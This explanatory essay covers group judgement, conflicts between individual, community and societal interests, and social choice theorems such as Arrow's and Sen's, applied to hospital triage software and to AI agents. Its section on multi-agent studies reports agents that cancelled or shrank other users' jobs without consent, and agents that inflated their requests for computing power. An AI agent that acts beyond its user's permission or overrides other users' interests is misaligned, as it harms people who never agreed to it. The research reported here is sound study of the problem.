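A more sophisticated voting rule would not remove the dilemma if it had to work for every combination of rational opinions and treat all members and all propositions alike. Such a rule must either accept all propositions with equal support or reject them all. In the court, three propositions have exactly two supporters each: that there was a valid contract, that there was a breach, and that there were not both. If the rule accepts all three, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects all three and the court must take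 a view on every question, the court has to conclude that there was no valid contract, that there was no breach, and that there were both, which is also a contradiction.

List and Pettit prove that the same difficulty arises for groups of any size, and compare their theorem with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about preferences. Real groups avoid the difficulty through compromises, such as letting one person decide, treating some questions as premises that settle the rest, or taking no position unless nearly everyone agrees.

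The problem can also build up over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then refuse in September to cut other spending. Software that polled a community on one question at a time could collect instructions that nobody could carry out together, even if each resident's views were consistent.

The dilemma shows that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members, so nobody can learn what a court has decided just by asking each judge whether the defendant is liable. It does not show that the court has a mind apart from its judges, since their votes and the court's procedure fully determine the verdict. Nor does it show that anything is good for the court, because the theorem concerns yes-or-no judgements, not interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Pettit later argued that organised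 groups are agents and should have some rights. But they held that something is good only if it is good for individual humans or other sentient beings, and that groups should have only those rights that benefit individuals. Their position is a counterexample to Hartney's claim that value-individualism rules out group rights.

Organisations with a stated purpose provide better evidence that groups have interests of their own. A football club that aims to win has an interest in dropping a weak player, even if most members would rather he stayed. Yet if every member lost interest in football and the club closed, it would be odd to feel sorry for the club, which suggests that its interests matter because people care about it.

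### Protecting a group and restricting its members

Even if a group's claims rest entirely on its members' interests, those members may disagree about what the group should do. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the wider society, from internal restrictions, which limit what its own members may do. He is sympathetic to the claims of indigenous peoples and cultural minorities, but reluctant to let them restrict their members. For example, requiring triage software to offer Welsh is an external protection, while barring it from using English with anyone who has a Welsh surname would be an internal restriction.

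Tennis clubs bind their members, and few people object, because members can leave. But people do not choose their ethnic group or mother tongue, and others may keep treating them as members whatever they do. Réaume makes a similar distinction about shared goods. She thinks a linguistic minority may have a right to arrangements that let it keep using its language, but not a right to make reluctant people speak it. Some shared goods would also lose their point if people took part unwillingly.

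A sample rule for DAISY forbids examining a patient of "religion X" unless the user directs otherwise. The kind of rule this is depends on who can make that exception. If the user is the patient, the rule protects believers from a hospital that ignores their faith, while leaving each of them free to accept an examination. If only a relative or religious leader could lift the rule, it would give that person control over the patient's medical care.

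The political theorist Susan Moller Okin objected that protecting a culture may harm the women in it. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* describes a "real tension" between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged or endangered cultural groups. Okin suggested that some women might be better off if their culture died out or changed. Her objection applies to external protections as well as internal restrictions. For example, a state might protect a minority from outside control by letting the minority's council run its own clinics. If older men dominate the council, they now run the clinic where a young woman would go for contraception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broader form of this worry, that group rights strengthen conservative elites against members who want reform.

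Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that the tension exists. Sassen (1999), in *Culture Beyond Gender*, replies to Okin that men and women in a minority may both feel oppressed by the wider society. Reducing discrimination against the whole group might weaken the demand for group rights, and Sassen thinks recognising this could also help fight norms that oppress women. This is a good reason not to treat a woman's culture as her only problem, but it does little to help a woman whose local clinic refuses to give her contraception now.

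Others point out that power withheld from a group usually stays with the state, which may not treat the group's members any better. An indigenous woman may have good reason to distrust both her council and the national government. This is a reason not to always prefer the state, but it does not refute Okin's concern that cultural leaders' interests may differ from those of the women they claim to represent.

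### Members, spokespersons or the group itself

A value-individualist would want triage software to represent the members of a community, including those who rarely speak at public meetings. Its designers would ask people what they wanted for their town as well as for themselves. They would count those answers and add no further weight for "the community". Where asking everyone was impractical, they could consult spokespersons, but only as evidence of what members wanted, and they would need to check what the spokespersons said with women, young people and dissenters. Raz's account leads to much the same practice, except that the designers would also ask whether the members together had a claim that none of them had alone.

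If an organised group such as a church has adopted a position on medical examinations through its own procedures, a survey of its members cannot replace that position. An authorised spokesperson is the right person to ask about the church's position, but not about what a particular churchgoer wants at the triage desk. Speakers of a language have usually authorised nobody to speak for them, so a campaigner who claims to speak for all of them may know their views well but still has no authority to decide what their position is.

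If Jovanović is right, the software might have to represent the group itself, and perhaps keep the Welsh questionnaire even if every current speaker preferred to drop it. But somebody would have to decide what was good for the language, and in practice that person's opinion would override the speakers'. Individualists can explain part of this view's appeal without accepting it, because future speakers are individuals too, and their interests may be a reason to keep a language in use even if its current speakers would give it up.

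## Why do individual, community and societal interests pull apart even when everyone acts reasonably?

Individuals, communities and societies can come into conflict even if communities have no values of their own. A nurse with a free hour at the end of a shift can go home, help her own ward catch up, or help in the emergency department, where the hospital needs her most. Going home is best for her, and helping the ward is best for her colleagues there. But if all the nurses go home or look after their own wards, the emergency queue grows, and every ward ends up with sicker patients. This can happen even if none of the nurses is lazy or misinformed. Psychologists call this a nested social dilemma, in which one act is best for oneself, another for one's subgroup and a third for everyone.

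### Keeping, giving to the team, or giving to everyone

To study how people behave in these dilemmas, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018), in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*, had students play a game for money. A computer assigned each player at random to one of two teams of four. Each player had ten units and could keep a unit, put it in a pool for their own team, or put it in a common pool. A unit that a player kept was worth €1. A unit in the team pool paid €0.50 to each of the team's four members, including the giver, and a unit in the common pool paid €0.25 to each of the eight players. In a harmful version of the game, a unit in the team pool also cost each member of the other team €0.25. Multiplying these amounts by the number of people affected gives the total at each scale:

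| Use of one unit | Player | Player's team | All eight players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | €1.00 | €1.00 | €1.00 |
| Team pool, harmless version | €0.50 | €2.00 | €2.00 |
| Team pool, harmful version | €0.50 | €2.00 | €1.00 |
| Common pool | €0.25 | €1.00 | €2.00 |

A player earns most by keeping everything, whatever the others do. But if all eight players keep everything, each gets €10, whereas each would get €20 if they all put everything in the common pool. Team loyalty can be just as self-defeating in the harmful version. If all the players put everything in their team pools, each receives €20 from their own team but loses €10 to the other, which leaves them with the same €10 as if they had all kept everything. The harmless version is less of a dilemma, because the team pool produces as much for the eight players together as the common pool does.

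In the first experiment, which analysed 101 players, the average player kept nearly half of the units, put 3.2 in the team pool and 2.0 in the common pool. About two-thirds of the players gave more to their team than to everyone, and only a fifth did the reverse. Players gave less to the team when giving hurt the other team (2.8 units, against 3.7 in the harmless version). The difference came from players whom an earlier test had classed as prosocial, mostly for choosing to split imaginary points evenly with a stranger. More selfish players gave about the same in both versions. A second experiment with 174 players had very similar results, and a mentally tiring task beforehand made no clear difference.

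Prosocial players might have chosen the harmless team pool only because it benefited the eight players as much in total as the common pool did. The third experiment tested this by offering both kinds of team pool and, for some players, raising the payment from the common pool to €0.40 each. Each unit given to the common pool then produced €3.20 in total, compared with €2 in the harmless team pool. The 169 players still gave more to their teams than to the common pool, and prosocial players gave no less to the harmless team pool when the common pool was worth more.

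The experiments show that people can favour their group without a shared history or any wish to harm outsiders. Players who expected their teammates to give more also gave more themselves, which is reasonable when teammates may return the favour. But the teams were only labels (Team Triangle and Team Square) and little money was at stake, so the experiments cannot show how strongly people would favour a real ward or neighbourhood.

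Larger rewards for helping everyone may still change where people contribute. Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2020), in *Multilevel Public Goods Game*, ran a similar game online, with groups of four inside groups of eight, and varied the return on the pool that everyone shared. As the return rose, players moved money from their local pool to the shared one but did not give more in total. Similarly, if a hospital paid nurses extra to help in the emergency department, those who had been helping on their own wards might move there, without any more nurses helping overall.

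How people think about their groups also affects how much they contribute to each one. Wit and Kerr (2002), in *"Me versus just us versus us all" categorization and cooperation*, studied people who could see themselves as six individuals, two subgroups or one collective. Drawing attention to any of these levels made people care more about that level and contribute more to it. They contributed least to the collective when they thought of themselves as two subgroups. Contributions to the collective rose when the researchers presented the members of a subgroup as individuals, or sorted people into categories that cut across the subgroups. A hospital that displays a league table of its wards may therefore make nurses less willing to help on other wards, even if their values and pay stay the same.

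### When every user has a separate AI agent

People now delegate many tasks to AI agents, programs built on language models that can act for a user. These agents often share budgets and calendars with agents acting for other people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how this affects the group, using five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. It compared a coordinator (one agent serving all the users) with a team in which each user had their own agent. In the main version, the team's agents could message one another.

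In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Each researcher told their agent about deadlines and what would happen if a job was late. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, teams that could communicate scored 30%, and teams that could not scored 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32%, 12% and 2%.

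Many agents did nothing, so greed was not the main problem. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen interfered more, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group sometimes gained while users who had not been asked lost out.

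Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. Teams with a lead did better than leaderless teams at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by their value per unit of budget, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator. This suggests that leaderless teams did badly partly because no agent was responsible for setting priorities. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports a similar pattern in safety. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to fix the harms they discovered, and appointing a safety lead largely restored the single agent's behavior.

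Another setting was a fully booked outpatient clinic. Urgent patients called during the morning, and the only way to fit one in was to move somebody else's routine appointment. A booking counted as a success only if the urgent patient got a place in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment. In some scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent came from several callers. For example, a 77-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, rings to postpone a routine test. An hour later his daughter rings about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has given her father metronidazole. Neither call sounds urgent by itself, but metronidazole can make warfarin dangerously strong.

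With all five models, the coordinator beat the team by 8 to 36 percentage points when the facts were scattered like this. When one call contained all the facts, the gap shrank to four points or less for three of the models. So part of the coordinator's advantage came from hearing every call. But in 57% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's team failed, the agent handling the patient had all the facts and still did not make a suitable booking. Opus 5's agents often offered a later day instead of giving the patient a routine patient's slot.

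The teams outperformed the coordinators after every agent was given three instructions: to give urgent patients an appointment that day rather than an alternative such as the waiting list, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators had scored 84.3% and 74.2% without these instructions. The experiment therefore shows that clear rules can improve a team's performance, but not that a team is better than a coordinator with equally clear rules.

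Telling agents to care about everyone may not be enough to make them work well together. In one test in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), four agents requested shares of a fixed amount of computing power. When agents based on GPT-4.1 Mini, a small older model, had to maximise total welfare instead of their own user's payoff, efficiency fell from 0.997 to 0.825. The agents had the same goal but no agreed way of pursuing it. Some reasoned that concern for total welfare justified asking for more than their own task needed, and when several did so, the system divided the computing power in proportion to inflated requests.

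### When similar agents make the same choice

Agents can also get in one another's way when each would gain by acting differently. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated commuters choosing every day between two identical roads. If *n* of *N* drivers take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. Everyone's trip therefore lasts 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly, and 100 minutes if they all take the same road.

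In one experiment, 50 agents built on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, learned each day which of two roads had been less crowded the day before. With this tip alone, they spread out fairly well, and the average trip took 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would probably switch to that road and it might become congested, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes.

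With 47 cars on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road could cut their travel time from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 by switching alone, so these agents were not in a social dilemma. They often said they stayed because of how they expected other drivers to behave, and the jam lasted all 100 days of the simulation. Six groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning averaged only 62 minutes, probably because some people habitually followed the tip while others avoided it.

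The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more, but it lengthened their trips by only about 3 and 5 minutes respectively. With a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, the tip alone caused a jam at the default setting. All the agents had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

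Ezaki and colleagues also put people and GPT-5.4 mini agents together in groups of 20 and gave everyone the tip and warning. The average trips, in minutes, were:

| Group | People | Agents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

In groups with many agents, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. This helped the agents too, since groups of only agents, 20 in each, averaged about 96 minutes. Trips in the last group averaged 71 minutes, but they were very unequal. If each agent had been driving a real person to work, those 15 people would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as the other five.

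A small random difference between agents sometimes prevents such crowding. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had nine agents choose between a server that could process six jobs and one that could process two. In four of the five models tested, nearly all the agents chose the larger server once they had evidence that it was working, so they finished about six jobs when eight were possible. Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the average to 7.25 jobs with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Giving all the agents the same number worked much less well, and with Sol the result was worse than with no number. Two other models made almost no use of the numbers.

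The value of more sophisticated agents may also depend on how much there is to share. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents based on very small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points for electric cars. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of them, agents that learned from experience and came from different model families overloaded it more often than agents that chose at random. The more sophisticated agents rarely overloaded the resource when it could serve more than half.

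Johnson also found that individuals could do well while the group did badly. When the resource had room for only one agent, demand exceeded capacity 92% of the time, yet some agents won 84% of their rounds. However, an agent also wins by holding back when too many others try, so a high score does not mean that it used the resource much. Johnson also fixed the simple agents' probability of trying for the resource at the proportion of agents it could serve. This in effect rationed the resource, so the result supports rationing more strongly than it counts against intelligence.

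### What institutions can repair, and for whom

In all these cases, the conflict comes from the rewards people face or from how their separate choices combine, not from a clash between ultimate values. Institutions can often change both the rewards and the way choices combine. The economist Elinor Ostrom reported in her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that isolated, anonymous people in laboratory experiments take too much from a shared resource, but that letting them talk leads them to take less and earn more together. Communication does not always help software agents, however. In the simulated clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they could not message one another and had to rely on shared patient notes.

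Mechanism design is economists' term for designing rules for self-interested people. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes it as reverse game theory, in which designers start from the outcome they want and look for rules that will lead people or agents to produce it. One method is to reduce the payoff for acts they want to discourage. In the harmless version of Aaldering and colleagues' game, a fine of €0.60 for each unit kept would leave the keeper with €0.40, so a selfish player would choose the team pool and receive €0.50. Fines of €0.80 for keeping a unit and €0.30 for putting it in the team pool would leave €0.20 either way, so the player would choose the common pool and receive €0.25. Mechanism design can help produce either result, but it cannot determine which one designers should aim for.

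Critics could therefore object that every repair already involves choosing whose good counts. A variation on the game shows how. Suppose the four members of one team start with 20 units each and the four members of the other with 10. If everyone keeps their units, the richer players have €20 each and the poorer ones €10. If everyone uses the harmless team pools, they get €40 and €20. If everyone uses the common pool, all eight get €30. Both schemes leave every player better off than if everyone kept their units, and both produce €240 in total. Yet the richer team has reason to prefer the team pools, and the poorer team the common pool. Better incentives cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about fairness.

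The objection is convincing for the shared computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues set the jobs' values themselves, to match the priorities that users' requests implied. They checked that changing the values without changing their order would rarely affect whether the coordinator or the team did better, but in this check they did not consider a different order or give any credit for sharing. They instructed the lead not to aim for equal shares and called giving a user nothing "a normal, defensible outcome". A researcher whose jobs got nothing could agree that the lead had maximised the score and still reject the score as a measure of what the group owed its members.

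Appointing someone to decide does not avoid the problem. Paliskara and colleagues ran a similar test in which agents competed to get software changes into a release. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. With no lead, telling the agents the release manager's order of priority raised the score to 97%, though the researchers ran this version only a few times. This worked because somebody had already decided which changes mattered most. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) adds that the power to allocate resources can create lasting differences between agents even if nobody gave them unequal objectives.

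But not every repair favours some users over others. The random numbers for the servers favoured nobody in advance, and with Sol they raised the average agent's chance of finishing its job from about two-thirds to four-fifths. Another repair dealt with messages that arrived too late. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios, a man with coeliac disease asks his colleagues not to spend their shared dinner budget on special gluten-free dishes for him. Agents often placed group orders before reading messages about such requests. The researchers tested a check that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, whoever had made the request. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73% succeeded with the check, compared with 46% without it.

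Some repairs put one person before another on grounds that both can accept, as when the clinic's instructions let urgent patients go ahead of routine ones. In the case of the two roads, by contrast, an even split would have added more than 16 minutes to the trip of each of the five people in the last group. They had done nothing wrong, but their short trips depended on 15 other drivers choosing badly, and it is hard to see what valid claim they had to that advantage.

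A repair that helps every participant can still harm people who aren't counted as participants. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* begins with clear boundaries around the resource and the people entitled to use it. It also recommends that most of the people affected by the rules on use be able to help change them. The villages along an irrigation canal could draw the boundary around themselves, give every household a vote and share the water fairly, yet leave too little for farmers downstream. For those farmers, the villages' cooperation would be like the harmful team pool, which paid its members partly at other people's expense.

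## Can any rule for combining values satisfy every scale at once?

Better incentives can help people reach a goal, but somebody still has to choose the goal. A fair way to choose might be to ask everyone affected and combine their answers by a rule that favours nobody. Economists and philosophers have proved that no such rule can do everything people might reasonably expect of it.

### A vote that goes in a circle

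Suppose the hospital in the Welsh-speaking town has a board of three: a patient, a town councillor and a public health official. They can afford one change to the triage software. The Fast option shortens the questionnaire, the Welsh option brings back the Welsh version, and the Survey option adds questions that would help the authorities spot outbreaks. The members rank them as follows:

| | Patient | Councillor | Official |
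|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Fast | Welsh | Survey |
| Middle | Welsh | Survey | Fast |
| Worst | Survey | Fast | Welsh |

Two of the three prefer Fast to Welsh, two prefer Welsh to Survey, and two prefer Survey to Fast. Whichever option the board picks, a majority would rather have one of the others. If the board votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, the chair can decide the result by choosing the order of the votes. Starting with Fast against Welsh leads to Survey, while starting with Survey against Fast leads to Welsh. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

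In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a ranking for the group:

1. Any preferences: the rule must work for every combination of rankings that people might have.
2. A consistent result: the rule must rank the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never in a circle.
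3. Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree.
4. Independence: the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. What anyone thinks of Survey cannot affect whether Fast comes above Welsh.
5. No dictator: there must be nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting, for example, fails the second.

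A board of just the patient and the councillor shows why, if we ignore ties. Suppose the rule ranks Fast above Welsh when the patient prefers Fast and the councillor prefers Welsh. By independence, it must do so whatever either of them thinks of Survey. With the rankings in the table, the rule therefore puts Fast above Welsh, and it puts Welsh above Survey because both members do. To be consistent, it must put Fast above Survey. Only the patient prefers Fast to Survey, so by independence the patient must prevail whenever the two disagree in this way. The same reasoning extends to every other pair of options, so the patient is a dictator. If the rule had ranked Welsh above Fast at the start, the councillor would have been the dictator. Arrow showed that the same result holds for larger groups.

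The theorem shows that no rule is guaranteed to meet all of Arrow's conditions for every group, but majority voting still works well for the many groups whose preferences never produce a circle. The political scientist William Riker nevertheless took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that Arrow's conditions are too strict, and critics have often criticized the independence condition in particular.

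The best-known rule that gives up independence is the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three voters ranking four options, with four points for first place and one for last. Option B beats option A by 11 points to 10. One voter, who already prefers A to B, then moves B from second place to last. B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Borda reportedly said that he had designed his method for honest people, but this effect lets voters gain by misreporting their rankings, as patients can gain by exaggerating their pain.

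### When the voters are scales

The voters in Arrow's theorem need not be people. Researchers have applied it to choices in which several criteria rank the same options. A designer could give the individual, the community and society one ranking each and look for a rule to combine them. With the rankings in the table, majority voting among the three scales would produce a cycle, as it did for the board.

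The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not limit the weighing of moral values in this way. One of her reasons was that a moral value can rank a set of options in only one way, whereas a person can change their mind about them. A rule for weighing fixed values would therefore not need to meet Arrow's first condition, that it handle every possible combination of rankings. This argument applies less well to a self-adaptive system, because a town's values do change and the system is meant to respond while it runs. Also, if the software works out the town's ranking from residents' rankings, the circle can appear before the software compares any scales.

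The engineers' division between hard and soft ethics avoids the circle by giving up Arrow's fifth condition. Suppose the software follows the law wherever the law ranks one option above another, and applies other values only where the law ranks the options equally. Society is then a dictator in Arrow's technical sense. This may be acceptable, since Parliament is not a tyrant and the law leaves many choices open. But if several patients and communities disagree about the options the law permits, the designer still needs a rule for combining their preferences, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too.

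### Personal rights and unanimous wishes

People might accept being outvoted on a hospital questionnaire but not on what they read at home. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that protecting such personal choices creates another problem. Howard Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) describes Sen's example, in which two people, the Prude and the Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the Lewd enjoy it. The Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy the Prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

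| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has the right to decide what he himself reads, and that society respects any preference they share. Three rankings follow:

1. The Lewd prefers reading the book to leaving it unread, and this concerns only his own reading. "Lewd reads it" is therefore better than "nobody reads it".
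2. The Prude prefers leaving it unread to reading it, and this concerns only his own reading. "Nobody reads it" is therefore better than "Prude reads it".
3. Both prefer that the Prude reads it rather than the Lewd. "Prude reads it" is therefore better than "Lewd reads it".

These rankings form a circle, so every option is worse than some other. If the Lewd reads the book, society ignores a unanimous preference. If nobody reads it, society overrides the Lewd's right, and if the Prude has to read it, society overrides the Prude's. Sen's theorem generalises the example by showing that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each. The proof does not use Arrow's independence condition, and it requires the rule only to identify a best option, not to produce a full ranking.

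The theorem shows that personal rights can clash with what everyone prefers, but not that they usually do, or that individuals, communities and societies always conflict. Sen's example has only two people and no separate community, and it depends on both of them caring more about the other's reading than about their own. If either cared more about his own, they would no longer agree that the Prude should read the book, and the circle would disappear. The same problem could arise between two neighbouring towns, each with the right to decide a local matter. If each town cared more about the other's decision than about its own, respecting both towns' rights would produce a result that both disliked.

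Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, studied another kind of protection, under which a group may rank one option above another only if every member consents. They identified exactly which sets of these protections a rule can satisfy together with a suitable form of unanimity. Their condition is demanding, but some natural sets of protections meet it. A hospital that promised its patients several vetoes would therefore need to check them together, even if each is harmless by itself.

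### Rights that people can give up

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights. The Prude could agree to read the book if the Lewd agreed not to, an outcome both would prefer. Unanimity would then prevail, but only because they had chosen to trade their rights. Russell Hardin, who also defended this solution, counted the right to make contracts among the most important liberal rights. On this view, a state that banned the deal to protect the two men's liberty would restrict their liberty.

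Sen objected that whenever personal rights conflicted with unanimity, Gibbard's system sacrificed the rights for the sake of people's wish to meddle. Howard Chang replies that the person whose right gives way is the one who cares more about meddling. Sen also pointed out that the Lewd could hardly check that the Prude was really reading. Chang treats this as a practical obstacle that doesn't affect whether the trade would be good if it could happen. The obstacle still matters to a designer, because software that cannot verify that both sides have kept a bargain cannot rely on bargains to resolve conflicts.

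Others give one principle priority. Robert Nozick held that people should exercise their rights first, and that society may choose only among the possibilities that remain. The Lewd would then read the book even though both men would prefer otherwise. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell instead argue that any principle of fairness will sometimes make everyone worse off, and conclude that policy should depend only on how well off each person is. Chang answers that a society can respect unanimity wherever it exists and apply principles of fairness only where people disagree. This seems right, and it limits how much Sen's paradox can show about hospitals. In an emergency department, preferences usually conflict, so the department needs principles of fairness anyway.

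The DAISY rule about patients of "religion X" is a right of Gibbard's kind if the patients can waive it. But a waiver means little if someone in severe pain must tap "I agree" before a doctor will see them. Joint rights are also harder to waive. If ten thousand Welsh speakers together have a right to a Welsh questionnaire, one patient can choose to answer in English but cannot waive the right for the rest. To waive it, the group would need a procedure for deciding together, which could have any of the faults Arrow identified.

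### Most communities against most people

Communities and society can also disagree solely because of how votes are counted. Suppose three hamlets of three residents each share a clinic, and everyone votes on whether its software should ask all patients about violence at home.

| | For | Against | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hamlet | 2 | 1 | For |
| Second hamlet | 2 | 1 | For |
| Third hamlet | 0 | 3 | Against |
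| All nine residents | 4 | 5 | Against |

Most of the communities favour the policy, but most of the people oppose it. As in the discursive dilemma, two reasonable ways of counting the same opinions give different answers. Nobody has lied or reasoned badly, and Arrow's theorem doesn't explain the disagreement, because it applies only when there are at least three options.

The gap can be much wider. With 101 villages of 101 people each, a policy can win in 51 villages with 51 votes in each and get no votes anywhere else. A majority of villages would then support a policy that only 2,601 of the 10,201 residents (about 25.5%) want. Unequal populations can widen the gap further. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won 30 of the 50 states, although Al Gore received about half a million more votes.

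A value-individualist would count people, since on that view communities matter only through their members. Federations sometimes count communities, often to stop large ones from dominating small ones. That reason doesn't apply here, because the hamlets are the same size. The third hamlet's unanimity may also be a sign that the policy would do particular harm there, perhaps because everyone knows the receptionist.

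If the clinic can use different settings for different hamlets, it may not have to choose between the two counts. Asking the question only in the first two hamlets would give seven of the nine residents what they want, compared with four if the clinic asked everyone and five if it asked nobody. One resident in each of those two hamlets would still disagree. And some decisions, such as the order of a single queue, must be the same for everybody.

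### Preferences along a line

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that circular majorities are impossible if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite and, on either side of it, likes options less the further away they are. Suppose the board has to choose between questionnaires of 5, 10 and 15 questions. The patient wants as few as possible, the official wants as many as possible, and the councillor prefers 10, then 15, then 5. All three have single-peaked preferences about length, so majority voting produces a consistent ranking. The middle voter's favourite always comes first, and here it is 10 questions.

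Fast, Welsh and Survey do not fit this pattern. If they lay along a line, the one in the middle would be nobody's last choice, but each of the three is somebody's last choice. A discussion might help the board agree on what the choice is mainly about, such as how long patients spend at the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence that deliberation can bring preferences closer to a single-peaked pattern. However, whoever chooses the line may leave out what others care about. If the hospital treated its decision as only about time, the councillor's concern for the language would be left out of the vote even though nobody had answered it.

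Sen's paradox would disappear if nobody minded what others did in private. Sen hoped that people would learn to respect one another's personal choices, but a society can only encourage this, not assume it. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* extends a version of the paradox to the republican idea of freedom defended by the philosopher Philip Pettit and his followers, in which people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Defenders of this idea cannot easily escape the paradox by restricting preferences, because a person whose liberty depends on the neighbours happening to be tolerant is not free in the republican sense.

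### How much people care

Rankings leave out a lot of information. The patient may think Welsh almost as good as Fast, or much worse. One way to find out is to ask for grades. Suppose the board members, without changing their rankings, grade the options like this:

| | Patient | Councillor | Official | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Welsh | Good | Excellent | Poor | Good |
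| Survey | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

If the board goes by the middle grade, Welsh wins and there is no circle. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a voting method from this idea. When people submit grades, versions of all five of Arrow's conditions can hold together, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover grading. Grading works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If a cheerful patient calls "good" what a stern official calls "acceptable", the result may reflect their temperaments more than their values. When people's standards can differ widely enough, an impossibility theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

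Another possibility is to measure how strongly people feel. Sen found that this is not enough unless the numbers are comparable between people, so that the patient's 7 means as much as the councillor's. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes, Arrow had held that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". That is hard to believe in an emergency department, where nurses routinely judge that one patient is suffering more than another. Their judgements are rough, but a rule for combining values does not always need precise ones.

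Even perfect comparisons can be used in more than one way. Suppose Fast would spare each of 100 patients two minutes of distress, while Welsh would spare one elderly woman, who has lost most of her English, an hour of it. Adding up the minutes favours Fast by 200 to 60. A rule that gives priority to whoever is worst off would favour Welsh. More information about these patients would not show which rule is fairer.

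Counting strength of feeling also gives weight to prejudice. Bernard Williams imagined a majority who found the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. If the majority is large and prejudiced enough, adding up everyone's feelings could favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, because real bigots do not suffer that much. But Howard Chang points out that each bigot's feelings need not be extreme if there are enough bigots.

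Chang's remedy is to exclude external preferences, which are preferences about what other people have or do. This protects the minority, but it would also exclude the compassionate patient's wish to give up a place in the queue and the Welsh speaker's wish to live in a town where others speak Welsh. Many community-level values are external preferences. A designer who wanted to keep the benign ones would have to judge which preferences deserve to count, and people disagree about that too.

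### Training a language model by vote

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied both theorems to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Mishra concluded that no voting rule would let people with different values train a model democratically while meeting Arrow's conditions.

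One of Mishra's examples shows that the choice of rule can change the winner. Of the people rating three answers, 30% rank them 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 2 wins if the rule picks the answer with the most first places. If the answer with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice, answer 1 wins by 55% to 45%. Two companies could therefore hire people with identical preferences and end up with models that behave differently. Mishra recommends that companies publish the rules they use, which is sound advice even for someone who rejects Arrow's conditions.

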